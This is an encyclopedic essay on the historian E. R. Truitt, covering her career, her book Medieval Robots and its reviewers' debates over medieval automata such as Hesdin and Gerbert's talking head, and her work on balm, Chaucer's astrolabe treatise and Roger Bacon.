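# E. R. Truitt, historian of medieval science and technology

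## Training and career

Elly R. Truitt, who publishes as E. R. Truitt, is an American historian of medieval science and technology at the University of Pennsylvania. She studies how scientific ideas and objects traveled around Europe, western and central Asia and North Africa, and how people adapted them on arrival. Much of her work concerns automata, which are made objects that move or sustain themselves, or appear to. It covers both the automata medieval people built and those they imagined. Her two books are *Medieval Robots* (2015), about artificial people and animals in medieval culture, and *Necessary Inventions* (2026), about the thirteenth-century English friar Roger Bacon and his later fame as a forerunner of modern science.

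People who write about artificial intelligence read Truitt because she gives their questions a much longer history than they usually have. She was already arguing in a 2009 college press release, preserved as Medieval News' *Elly Truitt and medieval technology* (2009), that medieval people had grappled with artificial intelligence, the line between life and "not life", and the ethics of replicating nature. Her curriculum vitae of May 2024 lists a 2014 keynote on robots for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and talks in 2017 and 2018 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which led to a chapter on artificial intelligence before the computer. Most of these audiences study the culture and policy of AI, but she has also advised a doctoral project in human-robot interaction at Carnegie Mellon University and given a guest class in a computer vision course at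 Pennsylvania.

Some of her terms need explaining. Latin Christendom means the parts of medieval Europe where the learned language was Latin and the church accepted the authority of Rome. It excludes the Byzantine Empire, which was Christian but Greek-speaking. Islamdom means the societies under Muslim rule, including their Christians, Jews and other non-Muslims, so a Christian physician in Baghdad belonged to Islamdom. "Islamicate" describes the shared culture of those societies. Natural philosophy was the medieval study of nature and its causes, which universities taught largely from Aristotle. Astral science covers both astronomy and astrology. The single term is useful because medieval scholars very often calculated a planet's position to predict its effect on events on earth.

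### Wellesley, Cambridge and Harvard

Truitt was a medievalist before she was a historian of science. She told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, that the androids were her favorite part of *Star Wars*, and that she learned from *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade* that a person could study the Middle Ages for a living. She spent 1995–96 at Oxford and completed her first degree, in English literature and medieval and Renaissance studies, at Wellesley College in 1997. She earned a master's degree in medieval history at Cambridge in 1998.

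Truitt said in 2009 that she had just decided against a doctorate in medieval history when her former undergraduate adviser asked for help with a lecture on art and science in the Middle Ages. The adviser, evidently Katharine Park, a historian of medieval and Renaissance science, thought automata would be a good way to interest the audience. Truitt was fascinated and suggested that the adviser write a book on the subject, but the adviser replied that it would be a good book for Truitt to write.

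The later profile in Penn Today names Park, who had taught Truitt at Wellesley and hired her as a research assistant after moving to Harvard. Truitt had already come across a few automata while reading medieval French literature, and Park encouraged her to pursue the subject. Truitt had thought the history of science was about Darwin, Newton and the concepts that scientists had produced. Working for Park, she saw that it could include almost anything people had made or believed in their dealings with nature, and that someone who had come to the Middle Ages through literature could work in it.

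Truitt earned a master's degree in 2003 and a doctorate in 2007 from Harvard's program in the history of science. Her first article on automata, published in *Configurations* in 2005, dealt with knowledge and artificial figures in twelfth-century French literature, where she had first encountered them. A fellowship from the French embassy supported her in 2004–05, and the Dibner Institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology funded the final stage of her dissertation. The dissertation grew into her book *Medieval Robots*.

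### Bryn Mawr and the first book

Truitt spent a year at Harvard as a lecturer in the history of science and in history and literature. In 2008 she joined the history department of Bryn Mawr College, near Philadelphia, as an assistant professor, and she became an associate professor in 2015. She also worked on subjects other than automata in these years, and her 2009 article on balm won the Jerry Stannard Memorial Prize for work on the history of pharmacology and medicinal substances.

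Truitt first called the book *Magical Mechanisms*. In a summary under that title, written for a fellowship at Pennsylvania's humanities center in 2009–10, she offered it as a counterpoint to the usual history of the Scientific Revolution. Historians of that period often present the clockwork universe, the idea that nature works like a machine, as new in early modern Europe. Truitt meant to show that medieval people had been thinking with machines for centuries.

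The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, gave Truitt a Scholar's Award for a year of research and writing on the book (*Historian wins grant for study of medieval automata*, 2010). According to her report at the end of the grant, available on Grantome, a website that republishes public grant records, the award paid her salary for the academic year 2010–11 and her research costs until June 2012. She used it to read manuscripts in the United States, Italy, France and Britain, write two articles, and complete a typescript of 95,000 words, which went out to a press for review. The book appeared three years later.

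The grant also broadened her training, because the articles required her to master two new fields, the history of medieval astronomy and the study of how medieval authors wrote history. One result, *Celestial Divination and Arabic Science in Twelfth-Century England* (Truitt, 2012), examines the legend that Gerbert of Aurillac, a tenth-century scholar who became pope, made a talking head that foretold the future. Truitt uses the version by William of Malmesbury, an English monk of the early twelfth century, to work out what he must have known and how far Arabic science had already reached into English learning. Her argument depended on knowing both the astral science in the story and William's habits as a chronicler.

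### Arabic and the move to Pennsylvania

Arabic learning had been part of the automata project from the start. According to the grant proposal, people in Latin Christendom at first believed that automata, and the knowledge needed to make them, came from the Arabic-speaking world, and viewed them with both suspicion and desire. Yet Truitt's training was in Latin and the European vernaculars, so she could follow Latin Christian accounts of Arabic technology much more easily than those by Arabic authors.

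Truitt received a New Directions Fellowship from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation, which pays established scholars to train in a second field. The foundation's grant record, *Bryn Mawr College* (2016), lists the award as $208,000 over 36 months. She planned to learn Arabic, take graduate seminars in medieval Islamic history and visual culture, and study the diagrams and technical drawings in Arabic scientific manuscripts, according to Bryn Mawr College's *History's Elly Truitt Embarks on a New Direction* (2016). She wrote in her application that the training would turn her scholarship into "genuinely comparative work". *Medieval Robots* came out the year before the fellowship began, so she presumably knew most of its Arabic sources through translations and other people's research.

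The fellowship also led to a new job. In 2018–19 she was on leave from Bryn Mawr, taking Arabic and history courses full time at the University of Pennsylvania, where she also held a visiting fellowship in manuscript studies. She liked being among historians of science again, and that same year a post opened in the university's Department of the History and Sociology of Science. She moved there as an associate professor in 2020, during the pandemic, and continued to audit Arabic classes online while teaching her own classes. Her curriculum vitae now lists classical and modern standard Arabic, along with Latin, Middle English, Old French, Anglo-Norman and four modern European languages.

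Her present rank is a little uncertain. Penn Libraries' *Stranger Things*, the program of a symposium on magic and manuscripts that she co-organized for November 2026, lists her as Janice and Julian Bers Professor of the History of Science. Her publisher's author page, University of Pennsylvania Press' *E. R. Truitt*, still listed her as an associate professor that month. Most likely, the chair is new and the publisher has not updated the page.

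The book on Roger Bacon took more than a decade. Truitt was lecturing on his Elizabethan readers by March 2015. She spent February and March 2017 at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, whose visitor's page, *Elly Truitt*, gives her project as the circulation of Bacon's theory of technology in early modern Europe. She had a full draft during the pandemic, and in the autumn of 2023 she took it to Villa I Tatti, Harvard's center for Renaissance studies outside Florence. Her years of Arabic led to one of the project's main arguments, summarized in I Tatti's *Elly Truitt*, that later admirers of Bacon erased the Arabic authors he relied on from their accounts. Her next planned book compares the science that rulers fostered at Latin Christian, Byzantine and Islamicate courts between 750 and 1300, including engineering, navigation, alchemy and divination. Her University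 of Pennsylvania faculty profile, *Elly R. Truitt*, adds that she wants to know how far courts valued such practical knowledge alongside the natural philosophy found in books.

### Teaching and service

Truitt's course Medicine, Magic, and Miracles covers healing in the Middle Ages, using material from places as far apart as England and Indonesia. Students ask how people looked after their own health and their families', and whom they could turn to for help. Cole reported in 2025 that these healers included midwives, surgeons, saints and snake handlers. The class also visits the university's rare book library to examine manuscripts, including astrological tables, notes on the medical uses of alchemy, and a monk's testimony about an amulet against disease and demonic temptation.

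While preparing a course on medieval medicine, Truitt found a twelfth-century text on treating a fractured skull and showed it to a neurosurgeon she knew. He was amazed at how advanced medieval anatomy had been. Truitt suggested that perhaps modern anatomy is not so advanced. She was partly joking, but in her scholarship she also investigates praise of medieval authors for being ahead of their time. She wants students to ask how they know what they think they know.

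Another course, Science and Spectacle, starts with the throne of Solomon and the Byzantine Empire and ends in twenty-first-century Las Vegas. It draws on the history of technology, visual culture, anthropology and African American studies to look at what people have used marvelous displays for.

Truitt sat on the governing council of the History of Science Society, the field's main scholarly association, from 2018 to 2020 and chaired the society's committee on honors and prizes from 2020 to 2023. She also chaired its pandemic fund in 2020 and served on its committees for academic integrity and for diversity and inclusion. From 2010 to 2015, she helped run a working group on early science for a Philadelphia-based consortium of research institutions.

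### Reading unlike sources together

Truitt studies narrative sources as well as machines and technical treatises, because very few medieval automata survive. In 2009 she wrote that the earliest survivor was a mechanical rooster from Strasbourg, dating from 1350. Many more are known from records of objects that people owned or gave away, such as the water clock that the caliph of Baghdad sent to Charlemagne, or from designs that nobody built. Others appear only in stories. A historian limited to surviving machines would have almost nothing to say about the centuries before 1350. Technical treatises would not fill the gap, since they leave out most of what people in Latin Christendom thought about automata, much of which appears in romances and chronicles.

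Truitt studies romances, philosophical treatises, travelers' reports, household accounts, paintings and objects together. A romance can show how its author supposed a golden archer worked, whether by gears, the hidden powers of gemstones, or the stars, though it cannot prove that such a figure stood in a palace. Household accounts record what people paid for.

Comparing different kinds of source also reveals patterns that no single kind would show. In her report to the National Science Foundation, Truitt noted that automata appear in a wide range of Western texts, but that manuscript paintings of them are found mainly in Arthurian legends and histories of the ancient world. The Arabic manuscripts with pictures of automata are mostly copies of two or three treatises on how to make them, and the pictures include working plans. Readers were therefore likely to find instructions with the pictures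 only in the Arabic manuscripts.

Truitt can sometimes use the sources to trace an object from one court to another. In one case she described to Penn Today, a type of device appears in Baghdad and Samarra at a time when a Byzantine envoy is known to have visited the palace to see it, and a little later the same type appears in the Byzantine Empire. This sequence makes borrowing very probable but does not prove it, and Truitt says such chains are often difficult to piece together.

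Truitt's method groups medieval objects under a category that is the historian's own, a difficulty she raised in the abstract of a talk at Princeton (Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, *Elly Truitt, Bryn Mawr College*, 2010). "Automata" is an early modern word, and she credits its first use for a self-moving object to the French writer Rabelais, in the sixteenth century. Medieval authors wrote of copper knights, golden courtiers and talking statues, and had a variety of terms for them. Using one modern name for them all can hide some of what medieval writers meant as easily as it can reveal it.

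## What Truitt means by a medieval robot

In *Medieval Robots* (2015), Truitt follows automata in Latin Christendom from about 800 to about 1450. She begins with a water clock that the caliph sent from Baghdad to Charlemagne, and ends when European craftsmen could design and build automata with knowledge they had learned at home. For most of this period, she argues, people there knew automata as gifts from foreign rulers, sights that travelers described, or inventions of poets. They explained these objects by the hidden powers of nature, by the stars, or by demons. Western craftsmen began building automata only in the late thirteenth century, and mechanical explanations then became more common.

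Gulizia (2016), reviewing *Medieval Robots* for *Reviews in History*, wrote that no earlier book in English had surveyed the subject. Nocks (2016) reviewed it for the journal of the Renaissance Society of America, and Whitney (2016) for the *American Historical Review*. University Press Audiobooks' page for the book quotes the *American Historical Review*'s praise for a "suggestive and nuanced account" that established the importance of medieval automata in Western thought about science and technology. Other reviewers disputed several of Truitt's claims, including those about how foreign automata seemed and when Europeans first built them.

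### The definition and the word "robot"

Truitt defines automata as "apparently self-moving or self-sustaining manufactured objects" that mimic natural forms. The word "apparently" means that a metal bird counts even if a servant behind the wall is working it, as long as it seems to the people watching to move by itself. Objects that exist only in a poem also count, provided that someone in the story made them.

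Truitt treats "robot" as a near-synonym for "automaton" and hardly uses it after the introduction. She uses the word to connect her subject with the present. Morbid Anatomy (2016) advertised one of her talks by calling medieval robots "the hidden past of our robotic present". In an interview with Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, she explained the connection more fully, saying that people have used both medieval and modern robots to watch and police others, to uphold social boundaries, and to stand in for human company. Truitt thinks that people make automata partly from curiosity and partly from a desire for total control over something that can serve them. She points out that the societies that imagined and built these objects also used enslaved people as attendants, soldiers and laborers.

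The history of the word fits this argument well. Riskin (2016) explains in *Frolicsome Engines* that the Czech writer Karel Čapek based "robot" on a word for drudgery or servitude. He used it in a 1920 play for artificial workers grown in vats. Besson (2018), in *Les automates médiévaux, entre science & magie*, rejects the term because nobody in the Middle Ages had the electronics and computing that a robot combines with a mechanical frame, but that definition would also exclude Čapek's own robots.

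Wharton (2016) raises a more serious worry, that a modern word can make a medieval object seem more familiar than it was. She compares it to calling medieval women's religious fasting "anorexia", which the historian Caroline Walker Bynum took care not to do. But Wharton also sees that "robots" shows readers outside medieval studies why the book concerns them, and that the word "medieval" beside it reminds them of the difference.

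The word "automaton" is older than Truitt supposes. *Mensch und Maschine im Mittelalter*, a 2017 review in the German journal *Kunstchronik*, cites the thirteenth-century philosopher Albertus Magnus, who wrote "automata" in Latin. However, one philosopher's usage does not show that poets and chroniclers would have grouped these objects as she does.

### Gifts, envoys and the emperor's throne

Charlemagne received a water clock from Baghdad in 807, and a Latin writer described it as marvelously put together from brass by mechanical art. According to ArtsJournal's *When The Medieval World Had Robots*, most of the musical fountains, mechanical beasts and artificial birds in Latin texts came from courts outside Latin Christendom, in Baghdad, Damascus, Constantinople and the Mongol capital of Karakorum.

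Rulers used automata to impress visitors. According to the Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Robots at a medieval court*, officials in Baghdad led visiting Byzantine ambassadors through 24 palace rooms full of carpets, gilt armor and exotic animals in 917. The ambassadors also saw the caliph's automata. Around 1206 the engineer al-Jazari designed wheeled figures that served wine to guests at the Artuqid court in Diyarbekir. Truitt thinks craftsmen probably did build them. She told Omnia that every ruler had human servants, so a mechanical one was a way to show off.

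The most famous Byzantine example was the Throne of Solomon in Constantinople, which the Italian envoy Liudprand of Cremona saw in 949. According to a description by Truitt that Bryn Mawr College reproduced, golden lions roared and switched their tails, and mechanical birds sang. Liudprand first saw the emperor sitting a little above the floor, then looked again and saw him near the ceiling in different clothes. The lions and birds fit Truitt's definition easily. The seat appeared to rise by itself but resembled nothing in nature, so on a strict reading it was only the setting for the automata.

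Liudprand wrote that he felt neither fear nor wonder, because he had asked people who knew the throne what to expect. He could not explain how the seat rose, unless it worked like the beam of a wine press. Truitt thinks this comparison is far-fetched and reads it as an attempt to make a strange thing familiar. The *Kunstchronik* reviewer considers it a reasonable technical guess by a man who assumed that the throne was a machine. The reviewer's reading seems better, since a wine press uses screws and levers to lift heavy beams, and the throne needed some mechanism to lift the emperor.

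The disagreement matters because Truitt says that people in Latin Christendom saw automata as "explicitly foreign", and that the organ, clock and throne mystified them as examples of Greek and Arab superiority. The reviewer finds this too general. When the Byzantine emperor sent an organ to Charlemagne's father in 757, the Frankish writers recorded its arrival but not its effect on anyone. Franks later built their own organs, and a poet congratulated Charlemagne's son Louis on having the instrument that had made the Greeks so proud at his own court in Aachen. Latin visitors were also not the only ones astonished by automata. An Arabic text of 904 says that dancing swords, roaring lions and colored clouds stopped a caliph's envoy from approaching the throne in Constantinople, probably in 775.

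Reviewers also disagreed about how well Truitt covered the places that automata came from. Wharton praised her for setting Byzantine and Islamicate sources beside Latin ones. Besson complained that she focused on the West, said too little about al-Jazari and about how techniques traveled, and gave a book about Latin Christendom a title that implied it covered the whole medieval world. Eastern automata appear throughout the book, but Truitt is mostly interested in what Latin Christians thought of them. Besson wanted a connected history from Song China to Muslim Spain. Writing it would have required Arabic, which Truitt began to study only after the book came out.

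### The golden figures at Troy

By the middle of the twelfth century, French poets were describing automata far beyond anything a Western workshop could make. In a version of the *Aeneid* from about 1160, a golden archer guards the tomb of a warrior queen, and in a history of Alexander the Great from about 1180, golden killers guard a bridge in India. Truitt's MIT Press Reader essay, *Surveillance, Companionship, and Entertainment*, contrasts these stories with Latin Christendom's lack of knowledge about how to build complex machines. That lack may even have helped the poets. *Fugitive Figures*, an article on automata in Old French narrative, points out that writers did not have to forge parts or find out why the parts failed.

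Truitt's favorite fantasy comes from the *Roman de Troie*, a French poem of about 1165 in which Benoît de Sainte-Maure retells the Trojan War. Four golden figures, two like young women and two like young men, stand in the Alabaster Chamber of the Trojan palace. One woman holds a mirror that shows people whether anything is wrong with their appearance, and the other entertains them with tumbling and tricks. One man plays musical instruments. The other watches everyone in the room and makes secret hand signals to show each person how to behave better, so a courtier can correct a mistake without public embarrassment.

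According to Truitt, the figures check the clothes, bearing, attitudes and even thoughts of everyone in the chamber. She says this surveillance was meant to reduce anxiety. It taught courtiers manners, so they could be sure they would not embarrass themselves, and it assured rulers that nobody was plotting against them.

Benoît attributes the figures to learned poets skilled in necromancy. In this period, necromancy could mean magic done with the help of demons or a difficult art at the edge of natural philosophy. He describes gold and precious stones at length but doesn't mention gears or pipes. This is common in the texts Truitt studies. Authors borrowed craftsmen's vocabulary for the objects but usually made their creators highly learned men, and they cared more about what an automaton could do than how it worked.

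The four figures fit Truitt's definition because someone made them, they look like people, and they seem to move unaided. But the definition does not include perception or judgment, the fourth figure's most remarkable abilities. Truitt took up those abilities in her later work on artificial intelligence.

Gulizia doubts that such passages belong in a history of automata. Medieval writers learned ekphrasis, the exercise of describing splendid objects so vividly that an audience could almost see them, and he suspects that the golden figures belong to the history of that technique. Truitt uses the poem mainly to show what a courtly audience could imagine and might want, and it is good evidence for that. Gulizia's objection would be strong if she were using the poem to prove that goldsmiths made such things. It is still hard to tell which details reflect beliefs about automata and which are decoration.

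Gulizia also wanted more about the politics of Trojan ancestry. Medieval Francophone's *Troie* explains that, in another work, Benoît made the Trojans ancestors of the Plantagenets, England's ruling family. The figures were distant and pagan, but they were also part of a royal family's supposed past, which complicates the idea that automata were simply foreign.

Truitt's selection of texts drew criticism too. Gulizia thought she leaned too heavily on French literature and missed some of its irony. The *Kunstchronik* reviewer was surprised that she left out German romances, whose authors had taken up the theme from the French by the 1170s and used it in dozens of works by the fourteenth century.

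### Gerbert's talking head

The legend of Gerbert of Aurillac shows how a medieval author could use the stars to explain how an automaton worked. In William of Malmesbury's version, Gerbert studied the heavens and cast the head of a statue when all the planets were about to begin their courses. The head spoke only when asked a question, and answered truthfully with yes or no. In answer to Gerbert's questions, it said that he would be pope and that he would not die before he sang mass in Jerusalem. He took this to mean the city, but he fell mortally ill after singing mass in a church in Rome called Jerusalem.

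Astral science made this less absurd than it now sounds. Some of the scholars who predicted events from the planets also believed that a craftsman could capture the influence of the heavens in metal or stone by working it at the right moment. On this account, a head cast as all the planets began their courses would be connected to all the motion that followed and to the events it caused, so it would need neither a demon nor a mechanism.

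In her 2012 article, Truitt treats the story as evidence of how people in Latin Christendom regarded learning from outside it. The real Gerbert was interested in such learning. In *984*, Qandil and König (2021) examine three letters he exchanged with other churchmen about manuscripts on arithmetic and astronomy, which they treat as part of a wider movement of knowledge from Arabic into Latin. Gulizia thought Truitt's discussion of Gerbert excellent, and suggested one could write a whole history of scientific travel between Catalonia and Muslim Spain centred on automata.

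Authors disagreed about whether this kind of knowledge was wicked. In a late medieval moral treatise by Matteo Corsini, Albertus Magnus uses his knowledge of the stars to make a speaking statue, and a fellow friar mistakes it for an idol and smashes it. Corsini tells the story as an example of wisdom and treats the friar as wrong. Gerbert's legend, by contrast, presents him as a victim of his own desire to know everything.

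The head is the hardest of Truitt's cases to call a robot. Beach Combing (2018), in *Gerbert and a Tenth-Century Robot?*, jokes that it has no microchips, nuts and bolts, or legs. William does not say that it moves. It belongs in her category only if speaking without a visible cause counts as self-motion. Truitt evidently thinks it does, and in practice her category covers objects that seem to act by themselves, which is broader than her definition's wording.

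### Hesdin

Hesdin, a castle and park in the county of Artois in northern France, is Truitt's main evidence for the move from automata in stories to automata that people built. Count Robert II installed automata there in the 1290s. In *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, Truitt (2010) calls them the first built in Europe. They included six groups of monkeys on a bridge over an artificial lake. The park also had mechanized fountains, a bellows-operated organ, and a large sundial supported by lions and wild men. In 1294–95 Robert's household paid metalsmiths for work on the bridge and on a moving boar's head.

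Most of the article concerns Robert's daughter Mahaut, who ruled Artois from 1302 to 1329. A bill from 1304 includes 300 nails for re-covering the monkeys, whose badger skins workmen replaced every year or two. In 1314 the workmen added horns, which made the monkeys look like satyrs or demons. They also repaired gilded wooden birds that spouted water, and the following year they added a gesturing king to the birds. By about 1310 the machinery needed a full-time overseer, and the painter Jacques de Boulogne took the post for two sous a day and ten pounds a year. Truitt admits that no document shows Mahaut ordering a particular design. She infers Mahaut's interest from the spending and from her patronage of painting and sculpture elsewhere.

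The accounts are much better evidence of what was spent than of how the machines worked. Truitt thinks that weights probably moved the monkeys, given the fountains and birds nearby, but she allows that hidden people may have operated them. She supposes that water drove the king, since the birds beside him ran on water.

Robert could have taken the idea for Hesdin from romances, with their golden courtiers and eastern gardens, but Truitt also considers what he may have learned in the Kingdom of Sicily. He had spent seven years as regent there, in a place where Christian and Muslim learning had mixed for over two centuries, and he came home with Renaud Coignet, a knight from Apulia who oversaw the work at Hesdin. A pavilion at Hesdin was called the "Gloriette", a word first used for pleasure gardens in Muslim Spain. Truitt considers it extremely likely that the two men had seen such gardens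 or heard of them from Muslim sources. If so, Hesdin directly links the foreign automata of the early centuries to those built in France.

Earlier examples weaken the claim that Hesdin came first. The *Kunstchronik* reviewer mentions a gilded eagle that Abbot Folcuin of Lobbes commissioned in 971. It opened its wings to receive a book and breathed out scented smoke. The monks of Fécamp had a mechanical wheel of fortune in the early twelfth century. In the 1250s the friar William of Rubruck reported that a Parisian goldsmith, Guillaume Boucher, had made a drink-dispensing tree with a trumpeting angel for the Mongol khan. Truitt supposes that Boucher learned this skill in the Mongol Empire. The reviewer finds it more likely that he brought it from Paris, because otherwise the khan would hardly have chosen a Frenchman over Muslim or Chinese craftsmen.

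The reviewer concedes that these few cases do not amount to steady production in the West, so Truitt's larger point holds in a weaker form. Some people in Latin Christendom could make automata before 1290, but Hesdin is the earliest place in this debate where anyone can trace patrons paying for them year after year.

Duke Philip the Good of Burgundy rebuilt the park in the 1430s, and by then much of it was for practical jokes. Riskin quotes an account of the tricks, including a book of ballads that squirted readers with soot and water, and a mirror for people who had been dirtied, which covered them with flour when they looked into it. The Trojan mirror, by contrast, had helped courtiers look their best. Besson complained that Truitt quotes and paraphrases this material with little analysis, and he could not see how wetting courtiers exposed a gap between high and low culture. The *Kunstchronik*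 reviewer suggests a simpler social meaning, that the tricks separated insiders who knew them from newcomers.

### From magic to clockwork

Truitt argues that as automata moved into workshops, people came to think of their makers as craftsmen rather than philosophers or magicians. In the fourteenth century the craft guilds grew stronger and began to restrict technical knowledge to their members. Automata still depended on secrets, but these were now trade secrets and no longer led people to suspect demons.

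She finds a similar change in literature. In the *Roman de Troie*, golden tubes carry balsam from a basin at the dead Hector's feet to his nose and keep his body looking alive. Hector does not move, which explains why her definition includes "self-sustaining" objects. Translators and adapters retold the story until the fifteenth century, describing the apparatus in increasingly mechanical terms. Besson thought the chapter on automata and the dead was one of the best in the book, especially for its treatment of automata as "liminal objects", which sit between categories such as life and death or machine and magic. Gulizia was less sure of the suggestion that alchemy influenced these descriptions, a link Truitt admits is unclear.

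Truitt's account ends with mechanical clocks. A falling weight turns the wheels, an escapement lets them advance only a little at a time, and at the set hour the wheels trip levers that move the figures. A clock figure meets every part of Truitt's definition, and anyone who looked behind it could see what made it move. The surviving rooster from Strasbourg belonged to the cathedral's first astronomical clock, which Origins' *Paleotechnic Machines in the Middle Ages* dates to 1352–1354.

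Truitt then returns to the clockwork universe and makes her most ambitious claim, that the use of machines to explain nature goes back through medieval automata to antiquity. Gulizia thought she moved too abruptly from medieval workshops to Thomas Hobbes and Robert Boyle, and that this risked making medieval automata look more modern than they were. He would first set clocks and their figures in the context of diplomatic gifts and display. Besson called the clock chapter too short for such an important subject, and regretted that the book has no conclusion and has little about what later generations did with these techniques. Both have a point, because the claim that would matter most to historians of modern science rests on the shortest chapter in the book.

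Other historians of automata give the later centuries much more space. In an interview about his book *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines* (2011), Kang goes from the ancient inventor Hero of Alexandria to medieval legends of a speaking head, and then to the "automaton craze" of the eighteenth century, when Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited his mechanical duck. Riskin says more about the Middle Ages. She discusses Hesdin and churches where mechanical Christs rolled their eyes and mechanical devils stuck out their tongues, but her essay leads toward Descartes and the machines of the eighteenth century.

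Because Truitt concentrates on the Middle Ages, she gives the Arabic-speaking world and Byzantium a much larger part in the European history of automata and includes objects that nobody built. Riskin is more cautious about the connection with the present. She accepts that old automata are ancestors of robotics and artificial intelligence, but stresses that their makers had no concept of programming or information and were thinking about other things, such as the difference between living and lifeless matter.

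## Roger Bacon and the invention of the Middle Ages

Truitt's book on Roger Bacon, *Necessary Inventions*, connects how medieval people came to know nature with how later people described that knowledge. She had worked on both subjects for years and had already addressed the first in two shorter studies, one on a medicinal resin and one on a scientific instrument.

### Balm

In the Troy romances, balsam flowing through golden tubes keeps the dead Hector looking alive. Balsam, or balm, was a real substance, the fragrant resin of a shrub that grew in Arabia and the Near East. In *The Virtues of Balm in Late Medieval Literature*, Truitt (2009) asked whether John Lydgate, an English poet who retold the story in about 1412–1420, made up the idea that balsam could preserve a corpse or took it from what people believed about the resin.

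Ancient authors agreed that balsam was rare, costly and often adulterated. In the first century CE, Pliny and the army doctor Dioscorides both put its price at twice its weight in silver, and Pliny reckoned that a whole garden of the shrubs filled only a small shell in a day. Sellers diluted it with honey or henna oil, so buyers needed tests. Pure balsam was supposed to curdle milk and leave no stain on cloth. Pliny also accepted the claim that it sank in water and then rose again, but Dioscorides called this a mistake. Isidore of Seville, an early medieval bishop who repeated much of this in his encyclopedia, added that pure balsam left in the sun became too hot to hold.

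Truitt connects Isidore's test with the belief that balsam was hot by nature, which helps to explain how it could preserve Hector's corpse. According to Aristotle, a moist body decays when surrounding heat destroys its natural heat. The twelfth-century abbess Hildegard of Bingen classed balsam as hot and moist, the qualities of a living body, and wrote that a little of it kept corpses from rotting. By the time the judge Guido delle Colonne wrote his Latin history of Troy, in the 1270s and 1280s, an educated reader could find a physical reason for Hector's fresh face. Lydgate, who followed Guido, compared balsam to the soul of a plant, which gives life without feeling.

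Truitt's explanation is weakest where it relies on balsam being moist. Galen, the most respected doctor of antiquity, mentioned balsam's use in embalming but classed it as hot and dry, and Truitt herself describes Hildegard's medical ideas as unusual. A poet who followed Galen would have had only the half of the explanation that concerns heat. Truitt's broader conclusion, that the romances exaggerated real beliefs about a real drug, does not depend on balsam being moist.

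The Romans claimed balsam after conquering Judaea. They displayed the shrubs in a triumph, and Pliny called balsam a Roman subject that paid tribute like the people who tended it. Travelers to the Holy Land later wrote that balsam came from a Christian miracle, which made it, in Truitt's phrase, "a particularly Christian plant". Truitt's book on Bacon deals with how Latin Christians similarly appropriated Arabic learning.

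### Chaucer's astrolabe

*Making English Scientific*, Truitt's article on Geoffrey Chaucer's *Treatise on the Astrolabe*, appeared in the December 2024 issue of *Isis*, the journal of the History of Science Society. She had presented the argument in a 2023 keynote lecture, *Translatio Scientiae*.

An astrolabe is a flat model of the sky, usually brass and small enough to hold in one hand. A plate engraved for the user's latitude shows the horizon and lines of equal height above it. A cut-away star map, which includes a ring for the sun's yearly path, rotates on top of the plate. To find the time at night, the user hangs up the instrument, sights a star along a rule on the back, and reads off the star's height in degrees. The user then turns the map until the pointer for that star touches the matching line on the plate. The map now shows the sky at that moment, and the sun's place on the ring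 gives the hour, even though the sun is below the horizon. The same setting shows which signs of the zodiac are rising, which astrologers needed. Telling the time in medieval England was not always straightforward, according to *What Were Portable Astronomical Instruments Used for in Late-Medieval England* (2019), and many surviving instruments were portable.

Chaucer wrote his treatise in the 1390s. The IET, a British engineering institution, describes it as having a preface, a section on the parts of the astrolabe, and a longer section on its uses. Chaucer took the technical matter from existing works and called himself a mere compiler, but writing it in English was very unusual. He addressed it to a ten-year-old called Lewis, who knew little Latin. Truitt takes Lewis to be Chaucer's son, while the IET thinks he was probably a friend's. Her argument works either way, since she is interested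 in the child as an ideal reader.

Truitt argues that Chaucer was translating both from another language into English and from specialist knowledge into something a beginner could follow. Repetition, metaphor, simple language and the instrument in the reader's hand helped with both. Chaucer also adopted words from Arabic, which gave English a technical vocabulary. In Truitt's reading, he treats using the astrolabe as no less important than reading about it, because knowing nature requires experience. She thinks this idea is connected to his choice of English, presumably because someone with an instrument and no Latin could now find things out.

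Any manual is written for readers who will use the tool, so Chaucer's instructions alone do not show that he had a view about knowledge. Mitchell's *Transmedial Technics in Chaucer's "Treatise on the Astrolabe"* (2018) had already studied the instrument and the translation together. Truitt mainly adds a connection between Chaucer and the history of the word "experience", which she traces to thirteenth-century natural philosophy.

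In a lecture, *Translating Experience into Science in the Middle Ages*, Truitt (2021) began that history with ideas of trial and proof in Arabic scholarship of the tenth and eleventh centuries. Latin authors of the thirteenth century adopted and broadened these ideas. "Experience" and the closely related term "experiment" could now mean a way of confirming a theory, knowledge of particular things, or what people of different social ranks knew from their work. The scientific experiments of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were a much narrower set of practices, so a modern reader can easily mistake *experimentum* in a medieval text for a laboratory experiment.

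### Roger Bacon and *scientia experimentalis*

Historians estimate Bacon's date of birth from his statement, written in about 1267, that he had studied for forty years since first learning the alphabet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roger Bacon*, some think he meant learning his letters as a child and put his birth around 1220. Others think he meant the start of his university studies and prefer about 1214. Bacon taught Aristotle at Paris in the 1240s, gave up ordinary university teaching to study languages and the sciences, and joined the Franciscan order in 1256 or 1257.

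In 1266 Pope Clement IV told Bacon to send his remedies for certain problems, even if the rules of his order forbade it. Bacon quickly wrote the *Opus maius* ("Greater Work"), a plan for reforming Christian learning, and sent it to the pope with several related works and a lens. Molland lists its seven parts as the causes of ignorance, the relation of the sciences to theology, languages, mathematics, optics, "experimental science" and moral philosophy. Clement died in 1268, and Bacon died at Oxford in about 1292.

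The usual translation of *scientia experimentalis*, "experimental science," suggests something too modern. Bacon held that experience confirms reasoning from books or first principles and can also correct it. Truitt's project summary for the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science lists three purposes of *scientia experimentalis*: to support or refute theories, to create instruments and machines for seeking knowledge, and to uncover nature's secrets. Bacon's best-known example of the first purpose is the rainbow. He reported from measurement that its top never stands more than 42 degrees above the horizon, a figure that any theory of the rainbow had to explain.

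Much of Bacon's optics came from Arabic works. His account of the parts of the eye relies heavily on the eleventh-century scholar Ibn al-Haytham, whom he read in Latin translation. Another favorite source was the *Secretum secretorum* ("Secret of Secrets"), a Latin version of an Arabic book of advice for princes. Bacon believed that Aristotle had written it for Alexander the Great, and he produced an edition with his own notes.

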